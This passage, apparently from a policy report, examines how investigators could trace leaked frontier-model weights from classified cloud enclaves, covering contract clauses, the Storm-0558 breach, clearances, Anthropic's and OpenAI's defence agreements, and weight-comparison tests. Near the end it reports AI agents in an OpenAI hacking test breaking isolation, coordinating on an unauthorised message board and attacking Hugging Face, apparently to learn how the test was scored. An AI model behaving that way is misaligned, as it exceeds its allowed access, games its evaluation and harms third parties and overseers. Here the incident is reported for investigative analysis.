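### Whether a supplier can use these rights

Only the government holds these rights, so a developer whose model was in the region cannot use the clause to demand a report, a log or an image. This is consistent with the purpose the Department of Defense (2015) gave when it introduced the clause, which was to increase the security requirements for its own information in contractors' systems and to help the department reduce the risks from compromised information.

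The clause may even stop a willing host from helping the developer. The host may not disclose government data unless the contract authorises it. Records the host creates while storing that data are "government-related data" under the clause, and the host may use them only to manage the environment unless the contracting officer approves another use in writing. A log of who read the weight files is probably government-related data.

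It is less clear whether the weights themselves are government data. The definition covers machine-readable material that the government created or obtained in the course of official business. That fits a file that a developer delivers to an agency, but fits less well if a prime contractor keeps the file on its own platform and the agency buys only the use of it. In either case, a cautious host would share nothing with the developer until the contracting officer agreed.

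The clause does not define "authorized representatives", so the government could perhaps name one of the developer's cleared engineers. This may be the developer's best chance, but the government would decide, and the engineer would be there on the government's behalf.

The clause may also be missing from some relevant agreements. The Defense Department often pays for prototypes through "other transactions", which are exempt from most of its procurement rules, and the clause applies to these agreements only if the parties include it. The clause does not govern Venado, which belongs to the Energy Department.

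### The better-known clause on cyber incidents

Clause 252.204-7012, which many defence contractors will think of first, does not govern a classified enclave. DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) covers only unclassified systems, and it refers contractors to the cloud clause for cloud services they operate for the government. It could apply if the intruder came through the host's ordinary corporate network and that network held sensitive defence information, such as controlled technical documents about the region.

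The duties to preserve images, give access and support a damage assessment are almost the same in both clauses. But this clause sets a deadline for reports of 72 hours after discovery, and requires the contractor to look for evidence of compromise, identify the affected computers and accounts, and check other systems on its network. The cloud clause does not require this search, which is strange because the host is often the only party able to do it.

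It also allows the department to share information from a contractor with outsiders who may help diagnose or limit an incident, or whose missions the information may affect. A developer could easily qualify, but it cannot require the department to share. The department must try to keep the contractor's trade secrets out of what it shares, so even a helpful official might remove details of the host's systems that the developer needs. The cloud clause has no similar list of permitted recipients.

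### Contracts with intelligence agencies

Much less is public about the intelligence agencies' contract terms. In November 2020 the CIA awarded the Commercial Cloud Enterprise contract to Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, for use across the intelligence community. The CIA has not published the contract's terms on incidents. DFARS does not bind the CIA, which is outside the Defense Department. The NSA is inside the department but may also buy through the CIA's contract, so its terms could depend on which contract it used.

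The CIA may well require more from its hosts than the Defense Department does, but before the Vault 7 leak it failed to require good logs on its own systems. An inquiry's lawyers should get the contract on the first day and check how long the host keeps its logs, because this is their most urgent task.

### How Microsoft investigated the Storm-0558 intrusion

The best public evidence on how a host investigates its own systems comes from a breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's unclassified email service. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government officials and private experts, describes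 the group as linked to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in to a service like this, the identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Other systems accept the token if the signature is valid. The hackers had one of Microsoft's keys, issued in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. These should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let them open the mailboxes of companies and government departments too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. That year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after a manual replacement was linked to a major outage.

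The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, because it had bought a more expensive licence that included a log of every time someone accessed a mail item. Its security staff had written their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the alerts could have been normal activity, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Few if any of the other victims had bought the log, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail.

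For the first ten days, Microsoft assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or infected devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the effort proved useless. On 26 June Microsoft realised that someone was forging authentication tokens with one of Microsoft's own keys. Its engineers knew the systems well enough to act quickly. They worked overnight, and by 27 June Microsoft believed it had closed the route.

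The other victims were in a much worse position than the State Department. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the hackers had accessed its mail on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. When Microsoft turned on the premium log for Commerce, the log recorded only new activity, because Microsoft had not collected the older data for customers without the licence. Microsoft gave Commerce only parts of its other logs, and the department could not complete its own assessment. The hackers may also have started before the published date of 15 May, since Microsoft based that date on its standard 30-day log retention.

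Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary using a quantum computer, and assigned teams to each. Nine months later it was still investigating. The group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had acquired. Microsoft thought the two intrusions were probably connected but had no direct evidence. According to the Board, Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the theft took place.

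Microsoft nevertheless wrote in September 2023 that the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a system fails, which the hackers could have reached through the engineer's account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were relying on the explanation to judge whether Microsoft's cloud was safe.

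The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud companies had controls that would have blocked or detected the attack. It recommended that cloud hosts provide a minimum set of audit logs by default, at no extra charge, and tell customers and the government more about incidents.

A stolen model would be harder to notice than this stolen key, because the thieves had to use the key on Microsoft's own systems, where every forged pass left a record that the State Department or Microsoft could find. Someone who runs a stolen model on private machines leaves nothing for the host to find, so the inquiry would depend on records of the copying itself. Microsoft had no such records for the key.

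### What Microsoft changed

In the weeks after the discovery, Microsoft revoked the key, corrected the flaw, replaced other keys and improved its monitoring of the identity system. In February 2024 it began giving federal agencies the premium logs without requiring the premium licence, and it extended the standard retention period for audit logs from 90 to 180 days. The longer period would have helped Commerce, but it would still be too short for investigating a theft like Vault 7.

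Microsoft also started a company-wide programme called the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the review, reported significant efforts by Microsoft to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. His view carries some weight because he had led cybersecurity at the NSA and had just signed a harsh report. But he wrote in April 2024, three months after Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its executives' email. It is not public how far the changes extend to Microsoft's classified regions, which are separate from its ordinary cloud.

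The Board no longer offers the same outside check, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. An agency that doubted a host's account of a weight leak might have no comparable panel to ask.

### Digital escorts on Defense Department systems

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its most sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To meet this rule, Microsoft paired its foreign engineers with "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances. On a video call, the engineer briefly described the job and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government system. One contractor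 advertised the escort job from $18 an hour, and its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. One escort said "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work is malicious.

These systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are below the classified level, so the disclosure is not evidence that foreign engineers could reach an enclave that holds frontier weights. ProPublica could not establish whether Amazon, Google or Oracle used escorts.

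On a classified network, the person who types a command may not have written it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that it provided "a recording and a witness". He also said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. In a classified region, a cleared operator might similarly run a repair script that an uncleared colleague wrote elsewhere. Investigators should get a copy of the script and ask who wrote it as well as who ran it.

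The department does not seem to have understood the arrangement. John Sherman, its chief information officer under President Biden, told ProPublica, "I probably should have known about this." Microsoft maintained that it had told the government, but the security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention the company's operations in China or foreign engineers. Cotton (2025), the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the use of escorts "technically meets the requirement" on citizenship. An agency therefore cannot assume that a host's paperwork lists everyone who could have influenced its systems.

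Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days. Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern, and the Department of Defense announced a third-party audit and its own investigation of whether escorts had harmed the code of its cloud systems. Like a search for a weight leak, such an investigation is difficult because the department has to work out what people did years earlier from logs that may not have been designed for that purpose.

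In September 2025 the department tightened its security guide for cloud hosts. According to ProPublica, escorts must now be technically qualified in the systems they supervise. The host's logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, give that person's country of origin, and list the commands they ran and the settings they changed. But under the cloud clause, a host normally follows the version of the guide in force when the department invited bids, unless the contracting officer authorises another. An older contract may not require the new logs, so an investigator should check before expecting to find them.

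Congress went further in December 2025. The annual defence law now bars people based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems, according to Dudley and Burke's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025). The ban covers indirect access and applies even if a US citizen supervises the work, according to GovWin's trade summary, *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. The law also requires the department to review its existing cloud contracts. In March 2026 the department's inspector general announced an audit that the law had called for, the *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). These measures reduce the risk from people based in adversarial countries, but a US citizen with a clearance can also steal a model.

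### Whether the host should lead the forensic work

There is a good case for having the host do much of the work, because its engineers know where the logs are, what normal activity looks like and which records a thief could have altered. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Microsoft was critically important to understanding the Storm-0558 intrusion. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tried to recreate the attack, it could not forge an authentication token because it did not have the stolen key.

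One of the cloud host's operators may have taken the weights, or a fault in its software may have let someone else in. Even an honest host has commercial reasons to prefer an explanation that blames the customer. It may also compete with the developer, as Microsoft and Google do, so a leading role in the inquiry could give its engineers an unusually close look at a rival's model. A more ordinary problem is delay. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft was reluctant to share data with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until it was more certain of the cause, which took time that other victims did not have.

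Relying on the host's documents is risky too. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* reports that in late 2024 federal reviewers lacked confidence in assessing the security of a Microsoft cloud for sensitive unclassified data, because Microsoft had not documented that security properly. The government authorised the product anyway. Outside assessors help the government vet such products, but the company being assessed hires and pays them.

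The host should therefore run the searches on its own systems, using staff from outside the team that operates the region. A government examiner should decide what to search for, watch the work and take a copy of the raw records. An agency can make this easier before any leak by having the host continuously copy its administration logs to storage that the host's operators cannot change.

Investigators should also look for evidence that the cloud host never held. In the 2023 case, five days after the State Department called Microsoft, the government used legal process to get a disk image from the company that had rented the hackers a server. The image contained valuable information about the intrusion, and the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency each analysed it without having to rely on Microsoft's account.

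## The developer: clearances, log access and the right to examine

The agency and the cloud host can search their own systems, but the developer of a leaked model usually cannot search them. To examine the evidence, the developer needs cleared staff whom the agency agrees to admit, access to logs that other organisations keep, and some legal right to demand access if the agency or those organisations refuse.

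### Clearances and the need-to-know rule

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that involves classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then looks at who owns and controls the company, including any foreign investors, and the company's senior managers need their own clearances. Storing classified material at the company's offices requires separate approval, so a developer with a facility clearance may still be unable to receive a disk image from the enclave.

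Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If a developer applied on the day of a suspected leak and waited as long, logs that the host keeps for 180 days would expire a year before the clearance arrived.

The government can also withdraw a facility clearance when a company no longer has work that requires it. This could affect Anthropic, because the Defense Department has been removing Claude. However, the court noted news reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, so the company may still have enough classified work to keep its clearance.

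Each employee who would examine the evidence needs a personal clearance too. The employer sponsors the application, and government investigators check the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct. With rare exceptions, only US citizens are eligible. Frontier developers recruit researchers worldwide, so the person who best understands how a model was built may not be allowed into the room where the government keeps it. At Los Alamos, anyone examining a machine that holds nuclear weapons data would normally need a Q clearance, which the Energy Department grants under its own rules.

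Even a cleared engineer has no general right to examine the network. Executive Order 13526, the order on classified information, defines need-to-know as a decision by the executive branch that a person requires specific information to help with a lawful government function. Recovering a company's property isn't obviously a government function, but helping the FBI or the agency find a stolen model is. The engineer therefore needs an official to request their help, and the official can limit that request to a single log or file.

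Special access programmes are stricter, because the official in charge must approve each person added to the access list and often limits its size. If an enclave serves several such programmes, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance might have to join all of them to see one server's memory, because that memory could contain fragments of any user's work. Copying out only the records that concern the weight files would be quicker, but the developer would then depend on someone else to select them.

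The order on classified information has an emergency exception that lets an agency head disclose it to someone without a clearance when that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The leak of a model that could help build a weapon might meet this test, but an ordinary commercial loss would not.

Developers cannot use the courts to obtain security clearances for their staff, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of criminal convictions and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan wanted the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to decide whether the refusal was justified. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to three, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one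 has a 'right' to a security clearance". The Board could check that the Navy had followed its procedures, but it could not review the Navy's prediction about whether Egan was a risk.

People who are refused a clearance can usually respond to the reasons and appeal within the executive branch. Courts disagree about how far they may review claims that a refusal was unconstitutional, for example because it punished political speech. An appeal or lawsuit would take months at best, and winning would not establish a need-to-know. In practice, an agency can keep the developer's engineer out of its enclave if it wants to.

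### What Anthropic can see after delivery

The fullest public account of what a developer can see inside a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026. She found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deploying models on the Defense Department's systems "is limited to providing the model" to the department or a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot access the model, change it or shut it down.

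Anthropic also cannot see the prompts that the department's users type. Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the feature cannot block anything. Anthropic banned certain uses by contract but had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

These findings rest on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying the accusation that it kept a back door, but the department had an equally strong interest in proving him wrong and did not try. In March 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration without that claim. By the summer the government said that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that it feared a sabotaged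 update instead. Anthropic had also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

The findings cover Claude on the Defense Department's systems and may not hold for other developers or for the intelligence agencies. They also concern the running model more than the storage that holds its weights. Still, a company that cannot access its own model is very unlikely to have the logs of who read the weight files.

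Losing the risk scores does limited harm to a leak inquiry, because an administrator can copy the weights without querying the model, and that theft would leave no score. The scores could help investigate unauthorised use, such as a stolen account sending hundreds of unusual questions. They might also flag a suspect's questions to Claude about moving a large file undetected, though a careful thief would use a different model.

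Deployed Claude models do not change on their own, and Anthropic cannot patch them as it would ordinary software. To update Claude, it has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. A hash recorded at delivery should therefore still match the file years later unless someone at the agency or the host has altered it. Each update also adds one more retired copy for investigators to account for.

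The judge also described how cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these tests. An inquiry should ask whether the testers worked on a separate copy and, if so, what happened to it afterwards, because a test system may have weaker monitoring than the enclave.

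Some information reaches a developer informally. Anthropic evidently hears something about its model from partners or the press, since Michael complained that one of its executives had questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The department then listed this question among its reasons for distrusting Anthropic. A developer that hears a rumour about a leaked model could reasonably worry that asking its partners about it would provoke the same reaction.

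### Two rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Judge Lin did not think such questions could justify the designation. She wrote that an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute he relied on, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that her final order made the temporary injunction of March permanent. The government had already appealed against the temporary injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled on a related case.

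But in that case the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Claude on 25 September, by two votes to one. The exclusion rested on a different statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, under which the risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because it built in restrictions that stop Claude performing certain tasks. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the test, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

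The two courts are consistent about access. The appeals court considered what a developer builds into a model before delivery, while Judge Lin's findings describe what the developer can access afterwards. The appeals court's majority even said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. An investigator can therefore treat it as well established that Anthropic had no login to the enclave, whichever ruling survives.

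Varona (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

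Until that changes, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. It could probably still ask Anthropic for help with a suspected leak of an old copy, since having the company identify a file would not mean buying its product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered during the contract dispute to help the department move off Claude. But officials who have argued in court that they cannot trust the company might not accept its account of a leak.

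### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says it negotiated a closer role in its agreement with the Defense Department, which it announced days after the department's public standoff with Anthropic. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), the company runs its models only in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the systems that check what a model receives and produces. It can run and update classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses, and OpenAI engineers with clearances work alongside government staff. The company told the Los Angeles Times for *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that the agreement was still the basis of its place on the department's list in May.

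| | Claude on Defense Department systems, as the California court found | OpenAI's models, as the company describes its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Role after delivery | Answers the department's feedback and requests | Manages and updates its own safety systems |
| Users' prompts | Cannot see them | Its classifiers can check them; its statement does not explain who reads the results |
| Staff | No part in running or testing the deployed model | Cleared engineers support the government |
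| Where copies may sit | Wherever the department or prime contractor runs the model | Cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Logs of who read the weight files | Held by others | Not mentioned |

The cloud-only rule should make a leak easier to investigate. A model that runs on vehicles or laptops leaves copies in many places, and soldiers can lose the equipment. If copies exist only in data centres, investigators have fewer disks and people to check. However, the rule does not cover every copy of an OpenAI model in government hands. OpenAI's o3 is installed on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer, under an earlier arrangement with the Energy Department.

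OpenAI should also benefit from having its engineers close to the system. They may already have the clearances and know the staff who run the enclave, so they could start within hours. But they could not share classified findings with colleagues who lack clearances, including most of the company's security team. If they had access to the weight files, investigators would also have to treat them as possible suspects. Classifiers would not detect an administrator copying a disk, because they examine what people ask a model and how it responds.

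OpenAI's description is its own summary of the contract, written while critics were attacking the deal. As reported, it covers how the government may use the models and does not mention a duty to report a leak or a right to inspect the system.

The contract papers released to The Intercept do not settle the matter. They include an updated OpenAI agreement, labelled P00003, which expands the prototype deal of July 2025. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that the signed contract does not contain those words. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation.

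If the government's own lawyer could not say which version was in force, an investigator should not rely on a published copy for the terms on incidents. The copies are also heavily redacted, and the hidden text could include a clause about notifying the developer. Biddle points out in the earlier article that the contracts require the companies' engineers to work closely with the department. That cooperation may lead to informal warnings, but the developer would have no enforceable right to them.

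### Whether a developer can demand access

Owning the leaked weights does not give a developer the right to inspect a network belonging to the US government, which can be sued only where Congress or the Constitution allows it. The developer has to look for that right in a contract or a statute, and both routes have gaps.

A developer that contracts directly with the agency can negotiate a right to hear about incidents, receive certain logs or send a cleared examiner. Prototype agreements like those Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 leave plenty of room for such terms. A developer that supplies its model through a prime contractor is in a weaker position. Its agreement is with the prime, and a subcontractor generally cannot bring its own claim against the government under the prime's contract. The developer can demand that the prime report what it knows, and the prime can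 pass on a claim to the agency, but the prime can't grant entry to a government enclave. If the incident is classified, the prime may not be free to tell the developer what happened.

A software licence may forbid the agency from making extra copies or sharing the model, but a thief's copy does not necessarily mean that the agency broke those terms. To show a breach, the developer would need a promise from the agency to protect the weights to a stated standard, and evidence that the agency fell short, which is in the logs the developer is trying to see.

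The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue whoever stole it or acquired it knowing it was stolen. In extreme cases, a judge can order the seizure of property to stop the secret spreading. The Act could be valuable against a former contractor offering a model for sale. It is much less useful against the agency, because it does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government entity and does not clearly allow suits against the United States.

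A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1905, forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under it directly, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. This helps a company that learns of a planned release in advance, but after a theft there is no agency decision to review.

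If the developer sues a cloud host or a thief, it can seek the agency's records as evidence. Agency rules let senior officials decide whether employees may testify or hand over documents in other people's lawsuits, and agencies can refuse to produce classified records. The developer could challenge a refusal, but a judge is unlikely to order an agency to disclose a classified log for a private dispute.

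A claim for compensation is more realistic than a demand to inspect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about test data that pesticide makers had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government may therefore owe compensation if it discloses a secret after promising to keep it. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington let a drug company pursue a claim against the Food and Drug Administration for posting the company's manufacturing secrets on the agency's website.

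In both disputes the agency itself was responsible for the disclosure. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the government would argue that it had taken and disclosed nothing. The developer could claim negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that law excludes many decisions that involve policy judgment, such as how to divide a security budget. It also excludes the negligence of independent contractors. If a host's technician lost the disk, the developer would have to bring its claim against the host.

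A good claim can fail because the evidence needed to decide it is secret. *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) arose from the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that the Navy cancelled in 1991 after years of delay. The Navy declared the two contractors in default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The contractors replied that the delay was excusable because the government had not shared what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets.

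The Supreme Court unanimously left the parties where they had been on the day they went to court. The contractors did not have to return the money over a default they could not contest, and they could not recover their further costs from the government. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that companies and officials who sign such contracts know that secrets may prevent a court from settling a dispute, and so accept that risk.

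The same approach would hurt a developer suing over leaked weights, because the developer has already suffered the loss and the government holds the evidence. If the government successfully claims that the enclave's logs are state secrets and the case cannot proceed without them, the court would leave the parties where they are and the developer would get nothing. The earlier case was about a contract, and courts might treat other kinds of claims differently. The risk is still a good reason to put notice and compensation into the original agreement, in terms that a judge can apply without reading the logs.

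Judges are also reluctant to intervene in how the military uses AI. Early in its case, Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to suspend its designation, and the court refused. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during an active military conflict. A court would weigh a developer's request to enter an enclave in much the same way.

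The California case shows that suing can bring out documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic saw the department's written reasons for the designation only after it had filed its lawsuit on 9 March. The judgment came 171 days later, which is quick for a case of that size, but many logs expire sooner. The department's reasons fitted in a four-page memorandum that it could file in open court, whereas logs from a Secret network would be much harder to obtain.

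A developer that cannot get an answer from the agency can complain to the agency's inspector general or to the congressional committees that oversee it. Neither has to show the developer anything, but both can get information that the developer cannot.

### What the developer can supply from outside

A developer can do much to help investigators without entering the enclave, because much of what it knows about the model is unclassified. Moving unclassified information onto a classified network is far easier than taking information out. The developer can send reference data to the investigators, who compare it with their evidence on the classified side and need not reveal the result. If the FBI wants to keep the investigation secret, it could present the request as part of a routine inventory.

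The most useful item is probably a list of hashes for every version the developer has delivered. Developers usually store a large model as many separate files, each with its own hash. If investigators find a drive with only a third of the files, the hashes can still show that those files came from the model. A hash no longer matches once someone changes the file. Hosts often convert weights to a more compact format to suit their machines, so the copy in the enclave may differ from the one delivered. The developer can describe the usual conversions, but the host or agency has to record the new hashes. If a found copy matches no recorded hash, investigators need to test the model's contents or behaviour to recognise it.

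Delivery records help narrow down when a leak happened. They should show which version went to whom, when, on what device or connection, and who signed for it. If the leaked model is a version that the agency received in June, nobody could have taken it from the enclave before then. The developer may also have kept the encryption key for the delivery, or a record of who received the key. That could matter if the drive went missing in transit, before the enclave had any logs of it.

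Only the developer is likely to know everywhere else the same weights are stored, which can include its training computers, backups, outside testers' systems, several commercial clouds and other agencies' enclaves. The list can be much shorter for a special government version. If a copy of Claude Gov appeared abroad, investigators could rule out most of the machines that serve Anthropic's ordinary customers. The copy still might not have come from a classified network, because Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts as well.

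The list of places that hold copies of the weights has to be complete, because one forgotten backup can mislead investigators who rule out places one by one. The list may also be classified, since an intelligence agency might keep its use of a model secret, even from some of the developer's employees. The FBI should ask for someone with enough clearances to see the whole list, because a summary from the sales team may leave out the most sensitive customers.

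The developer's engineers can also explain which reads of the files are normal. They know how long the model takes to load, which tools open its weights and whether a crash forces a server to read everything again. They could give this information in an unclassified briefing, and the agency's analysts could apply it to logs the engineers never see.

### Why the developer's own systems are suspect

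A leaked file that matches the enclave's copy also matches the one the developer kept. The developer had the weights first and probably has more copies, on networks less isolated than a classified one. More of its employees may have worked with the weights. Unless the leaked copy contains something only the agency added, such as tuning on secret data, investigators should search the developer's systems as carefully as the enclave.

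The developer has strong reasons to prefer that the leak be traced to the agency, because a leak from its own network could drive away customers, bring lawsuits and weaken any trade secret claim. The agency would rather the leak came from the developer, which would spare it an embarrassing inquiry. If each organisation searches only its own systems and reports finding nothing, the FBI learns very little.

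The government can check the developer more easily than the reverse, because the developer's ordinary network is not classified and FBI agents do not need admission to a special programme to examine it. The company should immediately stop deleting its logs and give an outside examiner a copy. It should also remove anyone who handled the delivery from the internal search.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how much an inquiry can depend on records that only a developer has. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models, disclosed an attack that had taken place over the preceding days. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant instruction, had probably been responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what were supposed to be isolated conditions. The incident was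 an intrusion by running models, not a theft of OpenAI's weights.

Hugging Face could see the damage on its own systems, but understanding the attack required knowing what the agents had done and written during OpenAI's test. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published their own the same day. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

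An outside review of this kind is better evidence than a company's account of itself, and a developer can arrange one for its own systems without any agency's permission. But on a classified network, the agency and the host would have the records. The developer would be in Hugging Face's position, able to see that something had gone wrong but dependent on others to find out how.

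## Tracing a suspected copy back to the network it came from

The developer can help more once a copy turns up outside the network, because it can test whether the copy is its model. The police might seize a drive full of weights, or a new chatbot abroad might answer very much like the model in the enclave. Investigators then want to know whether it is the developer's model, which delivery it came from and who took it. Current tests are good at identifying a model, but they can identify the delivery only if someone marked or altered that copy beforehand, and none of them can show who took it. The results also depend heavily on whether investigators have the weight files or can only send queries to a service that runs them.

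### Comparing the files

Once investigators have the files, they should start by comparing hashes. A match shows that the found file is a copy of a known one, but not where it came from if the developer sent the same file to several customers. A match is more useful if only one enclave held that version, for example because the cloud host converted it for its own machines, since it then points to the host's region or its backups.

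Hashes no longer help once someone has tuned or compressed the file, so investigators have to compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from the same random numbers. If they did, one descends from the other or both have a common ancestor.

The method relies on the arbitrary order of the units in each layer of a model. If an engineer reorders the units along with their connections, the model answers exactly as before. Models that developers trained separately have no reason to share the same order, while a tuned copy keeps the order of its original. Zhu and colleagues measure how similar two models are, then repeatedly shuffle the units of one and measure again. If the models are unrelated, the original order has no advantage over the shuffled ones, so the chance that it scores higher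 than all of 999 shuffled versions is 1 in 1,000. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks how far the pairs follow the same order, which can give much smaller probabilities.

These tests detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, which is over a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2 itself and more than most thieves would use to tune a stolen model.

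The exact test fails if someone shuffles the units after taking the model. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues designed another test that first matches the units by how they respond to the same inputs. It gave probabilities close to zero for all the related pairs tested, even when whole layers had been retrained from scratch, and it behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs. But its probabilities are only approximate, and 141 pairs are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of, say, one in a million. An expert witness should present its results more cautiously than those of the exact test.

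Both tests classify a distilled model as unrelated to its source because its training starts from its own random weights. Comparing weights can therefore distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled model, which is hard to do from the models' answers alone.

However, a positive result does not imply theft. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, descends from Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released for others to build on. If an agency built its model from a published one, every other descendant of the published model will also test as related. Investigators would have to show that the suspected copy is closer to the agency's version than to the public one.

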